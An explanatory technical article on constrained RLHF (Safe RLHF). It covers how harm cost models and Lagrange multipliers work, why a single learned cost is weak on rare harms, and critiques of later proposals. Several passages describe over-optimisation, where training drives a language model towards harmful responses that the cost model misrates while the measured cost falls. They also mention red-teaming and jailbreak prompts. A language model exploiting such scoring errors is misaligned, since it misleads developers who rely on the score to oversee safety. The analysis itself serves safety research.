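# Alternatives to a single learned harm cost in language model safety training

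## What is a learned harm cost, and how is it used in training?

A learned harm cost is a trained model's numerical estimate of how harmful people would judge another model's output to be. Developers use it in the last stage of training a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and has usually learned from worked examples to answer questions and follow instructions. The last stage makes it more likely to give the answers people want. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their comparisons, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly.

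Ordinary RLHF uses one score, but people want answers that are both helpful and harmless. These goals conflict on the requests where safety matters, since a refusal is safe but often useless. Constrained RLHF therefore uses two scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness, and maximises the reward while keeping the measured cost under a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University say their paper *Safe RLHF* (2023) was the first to bring this kind of constraint into RLHF. The models they trained are small and old by now, but later work still builds on their formulation. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that handle images as well as text, and the experiment in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes its harm signal from a cost model that the Peking group released.

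In this scheme, human judgements about harm affect the language model only through the cost model's number. If that number is wrong for some kind of harm, the constraint is wrong there too, and nothing else in the procedure is designed to correct it. This section explains how people's judgements become that number and how training uses it.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

The training data for a learned harm cost consists of preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better in some stated respect. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to make these comparisons than to write expert answers themselves.

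To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952. Each response has a hidden score, and the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

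Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that wins the comparison, $y_l$ the one that loses, and $R$ the score. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. (Chess ratings rest on the same formula with a different scale.)

The reward model is a neural network that learns $R$ from a pile of such pairs. Dai and colleagues started from a pretrained language model, LLaMA-7B, and swapped its last layer for one that outputs a single number. Training then minimises

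$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs. If the network puts the preferred response ahead by 1, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it puts the preferred response behind by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the two scores towards the right order.

This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two score functions predict the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself. This is not a problem for helpfulness, where training only requires knowing which responses are better than others, but a limit on harm requires a scale with a fixed zero point.

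Once the reward model exists, the language model trains to produce responses that score well, with a brake:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The language model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of $\pi_\theta$ have drifted from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the responses varied, whereas training without it could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. It also keeps the language model close to the sort of text on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason applies equally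 to a learned harm score, which can't be relied on to be accurate on text unlike anything in its training data.

### The cost model

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge responses in two steps. The crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and child abuse. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, treating the two qualities as independent.

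In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response declines, and the other starts to give planning advice. The advice ranks higher on helpfulness because it does what the user asked, but lower on harmlessness. The refusal is labeled safe and the advice unsafe. In many other pairs, both responses are safe or both are unsafe, but the harmlessness ranking still puts one ahead of the other.

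The helpfulness rankings train the reward model in the ordinary way. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train the cost model $C$, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In the harm data, the "winner" $y_w$ is the *more harmful* response, so that a higher cost means more harm. The labels $s_w$ and $s_l$ are $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one.

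The first term has the same form as the reward model's loss, and on its own it would leave the scores without a fixed zero. The label terms supply one. Dai and colleagues justify these terms by imagining, for each prompt, a response $y_0$ exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and setting its cost to 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a harmful response is judged more harmful than $y_0$ is $\sigma(C(x,y) - 0) = \sigma(C(x,y))$. The probability that $y_0$ is judged more harmful than a harmless response is $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. Both can be written as $\sigma(s \cdot C(x,y))$, the expression in the loss. Each safety label therefore works as one more comparison, against the imagined borderline response.

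Suppose that partway through training the cost model gives the planning advice a cost of 2 and the refusal a cost of 1. The order is right, so the comparison term adds only 0.31 to the loss. The advice correctly has a positive cost, and its label term adds 0.13. The refusal also has a positive cost, although people labelled it harmless, so its label term adds 1.31, about three quarters of the total. The next updates will mostly lower the refusal's cost until it falls below zero.

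In the ICLR version of *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the first round's harm comparisons alone, without the safety labels. It predicted 69.5% of the preferences in the test set correctly, but the sign of its score matched only 55.4% of the safety labels. Safe and unsafe responses overlapped along the whole range of scores, so no limit on the score could separate them. The labels also seem to have helped with ranking, since the full cost model predicted preferences more accurately too.

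Both kinds of judgement reduce the 14 categories to one dimension. A crowdworker considers each category, but the loss contains only a yes or no and an ordering. An insult and a recipe for a weapon can therefore have the same cost, and the training target doesn't record which kind of harm led to it.

### From a ban on harmful responses to a limit on the average

With a meaningful zero in hand, the natural aim is to maximise reward while allowing no harmful response at all:

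$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \;\; \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y$$

Dai and colleagues write this down as their goal and then give it up, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee anything about *every* response. It learns from samples, and a language model can produce vastly more responses than anyone will ever sample. They put a limit on the average in its place:

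$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d$$

This is the expected-cost constraint. The averages are over the training prompts and the current language model's responses to them. The developers choose the safety margin $d$, and the constraint holds when the average cost is at most $-d$. Dai and colleagues set this limit at 0 in their first round of training and at $-3$ in the second and third. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) restates the problem in the same form, with the pull towards the reference model included in the objective.

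The switch to an average weakens the constraint more than the similar notation suggests. Suppose 99 of 100 responses have a cost of $-4$ and one has a cost of $+20$. The average is $-3.76$, so the constraint holds even at the stricter limit. Very safe responses offset very harmful ones, and a kind of harm that comes up once in a hundred prompts gets a hundredth of the weight. A larger $d$ helps somewhat, but it pushes costs down everywhere, including on harmless requests.

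### How the multiplier moves

A constraint is awkward to train against, whereas a penalty is easy. The Lagrangian method turns the one into the other with a weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, on the cost:

$$\min_\theta \, \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

$\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. Suppose the language model could answer a prompt with a harmful response of reward 2 and cost 3, or a safer one of reward 1 and cost $-2$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the harmful response is worth $2 - 0.3 = 1.7$ and the safer one $1 + 0.2 = 1.2$, so training favours the harmful response. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the values are 0.5 and 2, so training favours the safer one. The two responses are worth the same at $\lambda = 0.2$, and training favours the safer one at any higher value.

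Nobody has to guess the right price in advance. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the language model with $\lambda$ held still, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far any one update can go. The second updates $\lambda$ with the language model held still:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k)$$

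The step size is $\alpha$, and a moving average of recent cost-model outputs approximates the expected cost. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive.

In the second round, $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.04 and $d$ is 3, so the limit on the average cost is $-3$. If recent responses have an average cost of $-1$, the average is on the harmless side of zero but still above the limit, and $J_C = -1 + 3 = 2$. The logarithm of $\lambda$ then rises by $0.04 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 0.04$, which raises $\lambda$ from 0.5 to about 0.520. If the average cost later falls to $-5$, then $J_C = -2$, the logarithm drops by about 0.042, and $\lambda$ falls to about 0.499. Because each step is small, the multiplier changes substantially only when the average cost stays on one side of the limit for many steps.

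In the actual loss, Dai and colleagues divide everything by $1 + \lambda$, so the reward's share is $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost's share is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The first of the two updates above raises the cost's share from 33.3% to 34.2%. They also subtract half of the reference-model penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. After the division, the pull towards the reference model is equally strong for any value of $\lambda$.

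The same rule applies beyond language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the most practical way, in many cases, to train under a constraint. When the system exceeds its cost limit, the multiplier grows and unsafe behaviour is penalised more heavily. But besides the language model itself, training needs the frozen reference model, the reward model, the cost model, and usually two more networks to estimate how much reward and cost are still to come. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues say the usual Lagrangian methods take a lot of computation and are often unstable.

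### What the experiment found

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that follows instructions and had no particular safety training. They chose it partly because it gives both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompts, so pairs of its answers are informative. They then ran the procedure three times. In each round they sampled three to six responses per prompt from the current model, had crowdworkers label and rank them (about 30,000 pairs a round), trained a new reward model and cost model, and then trained the language model against both. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also looked for prompts that still drew harmful answers from the current model (red-teaming). They added 464 such prompts in the second round and 636 in the third.

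Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for Beaver-v3, the model at the end of the third round. When human judges compared the two models' responses head-to-head, Beaver-v3 gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, a 238-point lead means winning about four comparisons in five. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points on helpfulness and 268 on harmlessness.

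This is a large effect, and it comes from human labels, so it does not rely on the cost model to score the model it helped train. But the evaluation prompts came from much the same sources as the training prompts. The group wrote some to cover the 14 categories, held out some from public datasets, and set aside a tenth of each red-teaming batch. The 2.45% is therefore a rate for kinds of harm similar to those in training. It also combines all 14 categories, so a category with few prompts could have a much higher rate without noticeably changing the overall figure.

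Two further comparisons test the design. The first replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed weight, so the language model maximised $R - \nu C$ throughout. Dai and colleagues ran a coarse search over four orders of magnitude, setting $\nu$ to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. With the two lowest weights, the model over-optimised helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and with the three highest it did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but these still fell short of Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the responses against Alpaca-7B's. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the value the multiplier settles at should have the same optimum as the constrained problem. Safe RLHF's advantage therefore probably comes more from finding that weight, and letting it change as the model changes, than from reaching a result that no fixed weight could.

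In a second comparison, Dai and colleagues had annotators label the first round's responses again, using one merged question about overall preference. Crowdworkers had agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when the questions were separate, but agreed 61.65% of the time on the merged question. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements and fewer than 80% of the merged ones. Ordinary RLHF on the merged labels made the model notably more helpful, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

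Splitting the question evidently helps, but people still agreed on only 66.53% of the safety judgements. These 70 people had passed an accuracy test that most of the roughly 200 candidates failed, and they worked from written guides with examples. Such disagreements can average out over thousands of examples of a kind of harm, but may not over a few dozen.

### Preference training without a separate score

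All of the above needs a scoring model and reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that for ordinary preference training one can do without either, and several later safety methods build on their result. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the fact that the objective with the reference-model penalty has an exact solution: the best language model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the language model, as $R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between responses to one prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the language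 model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is again the *better* response. Minimising the loss makes it more likely and the other less likely, relative to the reference model, and the effect is strongest on pairs that the language model currently ranks in the wrong order. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, the implied lead is only $0.1 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.14$, a predicted preference of 53%, so the loss still strongly favours widening the gap. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the pull towards the reference model is now implicit in the loss.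 Plain DPO also still lacks a zero point, so it can learn that one response is worse than another but cannot represent that both are unacceptable.

Four families of methods change where the harm judgement comes from or what training does with it. Direct training on safety-labelled preferences removes the cost model. *BSO* (2026) describes one such method, SafeDPO, as flipping every pair in which the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, then training with the DPO loss plus a safety margin. Rule-based rewards come from a grader, a language model that judges whether written yes-or-no statements are true of a response. Separate costs give each kind of harm its own score and limit, which the general theory of constrained reinforcement learning has always allowed. Inference-time classifiers check prompts or responses while the system is in use and can block them. Dai and colleagues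 thought such checks, before and after the model answers, were warranted in addition to their training.

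## Why is a single cost model weakest where harmful examples are scarce?

A cost model can be accurate on most responses and still be unreliable on one kind of harm. This weakness has four causes. People have labelled few examples of some harms. A single score covers every harm, so the model is fitted mostly to the common ones. Safety training shifts the language model towards responses unlike those the cost model was trained on. Finally, the training constraint limits the average cost, which a rare failure may barely change.

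These causes need different remedies. More labels would make up for a shortage of labels, for example, but even a perfect cost model would leave a constraint that only limits an average. (Critics also object to the Bradley–Terry model itself and to cost models that react to keywords, but those problems affect common harms too.)

### Few labels for some harms

Two public datasets from the Peking University group behind Safe RLHF show how uneven the supply of labels is. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had Alpaca-7B respond several times to each prompt in a set that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Each entry pairs a prompt with one response. Crowdworkers first checked each entry against 14 categories of harm and then ranked the responses. Safe RLHF used the same two steps. The crowdworkers had to rank every safe response as more harmless than every unsafe one.

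The larger of the two BeaverTails releases has 333,963 entries, of which 55.36% are unsafe. Two later papers that used the data, *SafeSteer* (2025) and *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024), report counts by category. The table lists the smallest categories and a few larger ones, with each count as a share of the roughly 184,900 unsafe entries. An entry can belong to several categories.

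| Category | Entries | Share of unsafe entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child abuse | 1,840 | 1.0% |
| Self-harm | 2,256 | 1.2% |
| Terrorism, organised crime | 2,735 | 1.5% |
| Animal abuse | 3,920 | 2.1% |
| Controversial topics, politics | 10,214 | 5.5% |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | 26,778 | 14.5% |
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 88,589 | 47.9% |

The 1,840 child-abuse entries contain many repeats, because several crowdworkers labelled each prompt–response pair. The release has 99,734 distinct pairs, each labelled 3.34 times on average. At that rate, the child-abuse entries come from about 550 distinct pairs and even fewer prompts.

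The cost model that Ji and colleagues tested learned from an even smaller release of 30,207 entries. If child abuse made up 1% of the unsafe entries there too, it accounted for about 170 of them, and about 17 were in the tenth of the data kept for testing. The sign of the cost matched the safety label for 95.62% of the test data. Getting all 17 child-abuse entries wrong would have lowered that accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points. Seventeen entries are also too few to measure accuracy on child abuse separately, since a model that is right 85% of the time could easily score anywhere between 70% and 100% on them.

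A cost model starts as a pretrained language model, so it probably learns much more from a few hundred labelled examples than a network trained from scratch would. But it still has to learn from the labels how to apply its general knowledge to judging harm, and what it learns can be specific to one category. In one BeaverTails prompt, a child describes abuse by a teacher and asks why it is happening. Alpaca-7B's answer suggests that the teacher may be trying to build trust, before adding that the behaviour may be inappropriate and that the child should tell an adult. The answer is harmful because it offers an excuse for the abuse, and a cost model may learn little about recognising that kind of harm from thousands of labelled answers about how to commit a violent crime.

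The extreme case is a harm with no labels of its own. Ji and colleagues ran OpenAI's Moderation API, a harm classifier that in 2023 covered hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, on responses from two Alpaca models. It flagged nothing under terrorism, privacy violation, or drugs and weapons, though human annotators, GPT-4 and the group's own classifier all judged at least half of the responses in each category harmful. These categories were outside the API's scope, which is how the group explains the misses. The test had only ten prompts per category, and the API has changed since.

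Developers can produce more labelled examples for the categories of harm they choose. For a second dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had language models write 77.6% of the prompts, one category at a time, starting from 30 handwritten examples for each. GPT-4 then proposed labels, and crowdworkers used its analysis to refine their own judgements. The dataset has 265,000 labelled entries, 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The paper charts the category shares without giving counts, but some categories evidently stayed small, because the group lists enriching the under-represented ones as future work.

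The new categories also make some rare harms harder to count. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism, the three smallest categories in BeaverTails, have no separate categories in PKU-SafeRLHF. Its definitions place child exploitation under sexual content, suicide under psychological harm, and terrorist attacks under violence and several other headings. A dataset could be balanced across these 19 categories and still contain very little about self-harm.

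### One score for every harm

The cost model's loss is an average over all its training examples, so a category influences the fit roughly in proportion to its size. The larger BeaverTails release has 48 violence entries for every child-abuse entry. Suppose a change to the network would lower the loss by 0.01 on each violence entry and raise it by 0.4 on each child-abuse entry. Ignoring entries that belong to both categories, the violence entries would lower the total loss by 886 and the child-abuse entries would raise it by 736. Training therefore favours the change, even though it raises the loss on each child-abuse entry by 40 times as much as it lowers the loss on each violence entry.

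A large network often avoids this trade-off because it can learn to judge both harms well. Pooling can even help with a rare harm that resembles a common one, since what the network learns about the common harm carries over. Some harms also tend to appear together. In BeaverTails, the labels for discrimination and hate speech have a correlation of 0.408, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55. If a rare harm often appears alongside a common one, the network will correctly label many examples of the rare harm as unsafe by recognizing the common one. But most pairs of categories in PKU-SafeRLHF have low or negative correlations, and in BeaverTails animal abuse has no correlation with misinformation. Pooling is therefore likely to help least with a harm that is both rare and unlike the others.

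The human judgements also give the cost model little basis for comparing the severity of harms across prompts. Crowdworkers rank the harmlessness of responses to the same prompt, so they never compare an insult with instructions for a weapon given in response to a different prompt. The safety labels set the zero point for every prompt, but they don't show how far above zero a harmful response should score. If the cost model gives one harm a cost of 2 and another a cost of 20, little in the human judgements supports that ratio, yet the constraint adds up costs from different prompts as if they were in the same units.

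PKU-SafeRLHF records severity, from minor harm that people can deal with themselves to severe harm that needs a national or international response. Ji and colleagues trained a separate classifier on those labels, while they trained their cost model on the yes-or-no labels and the rankings. The classifier separated safe from unsafe entries with 93% accuracy, but it correctly classified only 64% of the severe entries, compared with 85% of the moderate ones. Severity is evidently hard to learn even from direct labels.

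The group found that worse safety grades from annotators went with higher costs, and that a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, where the grading scale put the border between unsafe and safe. This is good evidence that the cost model's scale matches human judgement on average, but the comparison combined all the categories, so it can't rule out a poor match in a small category.

### Training towards unfamiliar responses

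A cost model learns from responses written by an earlier version of the language model, then stays fixed while the language model changes. Suppose the language model has two ways of giving a harmful answer to a rare kind of request, and the cost model correctly gives one a cost of 3 but mistakenly gives the other −2. Training makes the first answer less likely and the second more likely. The average cost falls, so the language model appears safer by the measure used in training, even though the second answer is also harmful.

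Researchers call the general problem over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the learned score, but human judgements of the responses improve only for a while and then often get worse. To study this, researchers usually replace the humans with a large "gold" reward model, use its judgements to train a smaller reward model, and train a language model against the smaller one. They then compare the two reward models' scores to see when they diverge. Gao and colleagues, who introduced this set-up in 2023, found that over-optimisation persisted, though larger reward models and more training data could reduce it. Adding data is difficult for rare harms because there are few examples.

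*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes overoptimization to a shift in the responses and uncertainty in the reward. The reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, so its predictions can be badly wrong on responses unlike those in the set, and training moves the language model towards whichever of those responses the reward model overrates. For a common harm, the training data probably includes something close to most of the responses that the language model will try. With 170 examples of a harm, far more responses are unlike any in the data. These studies are about helpfulness rewards, and there is less direct evidence on learned harm costs, but the argument applies whether training raises or lowers the score.

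An early remedy, proposed by Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, also used constraints, but its purpose was to stop training at the point where the learned reward no longer tracks real quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a two-step version of the method. The first step trains language models to maximise the reward without any penalty for drifting from the reference model, then compares the results with a gold model's scores to find the turning point. The second trains a new model to reach that level of reward while staying as close as possible to the reference model, using a Lagrange multiplier to hold the reward at that level. The method needs a trustworthy judge to locate the turning point. In a laboratory the gold model fills that role, but a developer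 who had a trustworthy judge of rare harms could have used it to label more examples.

Ji and colleagues provide better evidence on harm. They ran Safe RLHF on three Alpaca models, built on successive generations of Meta's Llama. When they used BeaverTails, whose responses all came from the oldest model, that model was judged more harmless than its earlier, untrained version in 83.7% of comparisons, but the two newer models improved in only 63.8% and 77.1%. When they used PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains responses from all three models, the figures were 86.5% for the oldest and 94.0% and 92.5% for the newer two. These results are consistent with a cost model working best on responses like those in its training data. But PKU-SafeRLHF also has cleaner responses, more varied prompts and a different labelling process, and some models may have had more room to improve, so the source of the responses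 probably explains only part of the gap.

Safe RLHF has its own protection against this problem, since the group collected new responses and trained a new cost model in each of its three rounds. Dai and colleagues report the test accuracy of each one, along with that of a "unified" cost model trained on data from all three rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
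| Safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Which response is more harmful | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |

The share of safety labels that the cost model got wrong rose from 4.4% in the first round to 15.5% in the second. The second round added red-teaming prompts, and its responses came from a language model that had already trained against a cost model. The cost model and the test data also changed, so the rise in errors doesn't prove that any one of these changes caused it.

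Ranking accuracy rose slightly in round two, so the new cost model was no worse at telling which of two responses was more harmful, but it was worse at placing them on the correct side of zero. A round of safety training may have removed most of the blatantly harmful answers and left more borderline ones, which would explain the drop because a small error in a borderline response's score can flip its sign. Even so, the language model was then producing those borderline responses, and the cost model got more than one label in seven wrong.

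The three separate cost models, each tested on its own round, averaged 88.7% on safety labels and 74.9% on rankings. The unified model, fitted to all the rounds, scored 85.8% and 70.4% on a mixed test set. The training sets may have differed in size, so this is only weak evidence that one score fits a varied collection of responses less well than several scores fit its parts.

Another round of labelling corrects the cost model's mistakes only on the responses that someone samples. If a kind of request makes up one prompt in a thousand, 94% of random 64-prompt batches will contain none. Red-teaming avoids this problem by searching for failures on purpose, but it depends on the researchers thinking of the harm.

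### A limit on the average

The remaining problem is that very safe responses can offset a very harmful one, even if every cost is correct. If 99 responses have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −1.48, which meets a limit of zero. The harmful response could have a cost as high as 198 and the average would still meet the limit.

The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, makes this worse. Because the average cost is below the limit, the update lowers the multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.5 and a step size of 0.04, one update lowers it to about 0.485. Training still pushes against the harmful response, because its cost of 50 counts in the objective at the current weight. But the weight depends on the average, so the low costs of the other 99 responses steadily reduce this pressure.

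Labels for rare harms can't fix this, because the cost model in the example is already perfect. If it wrongly scored the rare response −2, the average would be −2.00, and the cost would no longer discourage the response.

Developers can also miss rare failures because of how they sample a language model's responses. Ji and colleagues found that their Safe RLHF model still gave unsafe answers at a temperature of 1.0, where the model chooses words in proportion to their probabilities. Its answers were much safer at a temperature of 0.001, where it nearly always chooses the most likely word. Dai and colleagues plotted the costs of their models' responses after each round, with the models always choosing the most likely word. Such a plot shows a model's typical behaviour but leaves out harmful answers that the model gives one time in fifty.

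### A test for the alternatives

In Safe RLHF, the cost model learns about a rare harm from its pretraining text and a small number of human labels. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the BeaverTails labelers had similar cultural backgrounds, so even many more labels from the same team could repeat the same blind spots. When the cost model's score is wrong, training can push the language model towards the mistake while the measured cost falls, and developers who watch only that cost will see an improvement.

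Removing the cost model doesn't guarantee better results on rare harms. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, note that earlier work found safety training with DPO brittle on data unlike its training set. The alternatives therefore also need to be tested on under-represented harms. For each one, we need to know what supplies its knowledge of a rare harm and what happens when that source is wrong.

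## Can constrained training be repaired with a better cost or a stricter constraint?

Several proposals keep Safe RLHF's combination of a helpfulness reward and a limit on a learned cost, but change one part of it. Some train the cost model differently to make its scores more accurate. Others keep the scores and replace the limit on their average with a stricter constraint. Only a more accurate cost model can help with harms that the current one misses, because a stricter constraint still acts on the same scores.

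### Do comparisons push safe responses above zero?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe-RLHF*, trace the cost model's errors to its training on comparisons. Annotators rank two responses even when both are harmless, and the loss raises the cost of the slightly less harmless one. The safety labels lower it again, but $k$ responses to one prompt make $k(k-1)/2$ pairs and have only $k$ labels. They argue that the comparisons therefore outweigh the labels as $k$ grows, and that a response people labelled safe can end up with a positive cost.

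A small example is meant to prove this. One safe response has a cost $C_1 = -0.9$, and a second, also safe but a little less harmless, has an unknown cost $C_2$. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the part of the loss that depends on $C_2$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(C_2) = -N \log \sigma(C_2 - C_1) - K \log \sigma(-C_2)$$

The comparisons raise $C_2$ and the labels lower it, and the two effects balance where $\sigma(C_2) = (N/K)\,\sigma(C_1 - C_2)$. $C_2 = 0.1$ satisfies this when $N/K$ is about 2. Five responses make ten pairs, so $N/K$ is 2 and the safe response's cost ends up just above zero.

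The arithmetic is right, but it uses a different loss from the one Dai and colleagues give in Safe RLHF, which has one comparison term and two label terms for every pair. Five responses therefore give ten comparison terms and twenty label terms, with each response's label counted four times. In the example, each of the $N$ comparisons adds a label term for the second response, so $K$ becomes $N$ and the balance point is $C_2 = C_1/2 = -0.45$ however large $N$ is. More generally, under this loss, comparisons with responses whose costs are below zero can't push a safe response's cost above zero.

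The published loss doesn't have the imbalance that the paper describes as structural. The objection would hold for a version of the loss that counted each label once. A neural network could still score safe responses above zero, because it can't set every score separately.

A second worked example has a different problem. It gives a safe response a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe one a cost of 2.609, which is the right order, yet it reports a loss of 12.2. The calculation treats the safe response as the "winner", whereas in Safe RLHF's harm data the winner is the more harmful response. With the roles corrected, the loss is about 0.44.

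### Does the cost model react to keywords?

The other complaint is that the cost model rates harmless responses as unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to use social engineering to get into government databases, and the response refuses, calling the practice dangerous and unethical. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this refusal 0.70, where anything above 0.5 counts as unsafe. It also scored an explanation of how forensic scientists detect poison at 0.598. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the model reacts to alarming words rather than meaning.

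In larger tests, the cost model flagged nearly everything. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, it caught all 534 unsafe responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. It was also tested on the Safe RLHF model's responses to XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. It correctly judged only 18 responses to the harmless prompts and 14 to the harmful ones. A model that flags nine in ten safe responses will flag those with alarming words too, so showing that it is sensitive to keywords in particular would require comparing safe responses with and without such words.

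The figures are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. They imply an accuracy of 57.8% on safety labels, while Dai and colleagues measured between 84.5% and 95.6% on their own test sets. When the Safe RLHF language model answered 1,000 prompts, the Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 of the answers as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. Training pushes a language model towards responses that its cost model scores as harmless, so its answers should score much better than this. A shifted scale, or a cost model from a different round of training than the language model, could produce such errors.

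### A classifier as the cost

Pandit and colleagues train on absolute labels alone instead of the comparisons. They added a classification layer to Meta's already safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, then fine-tuned that layer and the last six transformer layers on 2,500 prompt–response pairs. The resulting model outputs a probability of harm. A human expert wrote and labelled most of the full collection of about 3,680 pairs. The rest came from jailbreak prompts (which disguise a harmful request as a harmless one), reviewed outputs of other language models, and 550 examples from the Safe RLHF data. A response is labelled unsafe if it contains any information that could assist misuse, whatever the user's intent. Under this rule, a suggestion that the citizens in a dystopian novel use secret codes and private networks counts as harmful.

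When Pandit and colleagues trained the classifier on the Safe RLHF training data, it outperformed the old cost model, correctly classifying 444 of 466 safe responses and 526 of 534 unsafe ones on the same 1,000-example test. The comparison controls for the data but not for the starting model. The classifier started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been trained to recognise and refuse harmful requests, whereas Safe RLHF started from the plain LLaMA-7B.

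Safe RLHF's own experiments, however, favor a cost model trained on rankings over a classifier's score. Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier and ran the rest of the training. When GPT-4 compared the results with the starting model, Alpaca-7B, this version improved harmlessness much less than the full method did. They attribute the difference to the rankings, which give training a direction. Training a classifier does little to make it separate two responses that are both plainly unsafe, so its score may hardly change as the language model moves from a terrible answer to a less bad one, a difference that rankings do capture.

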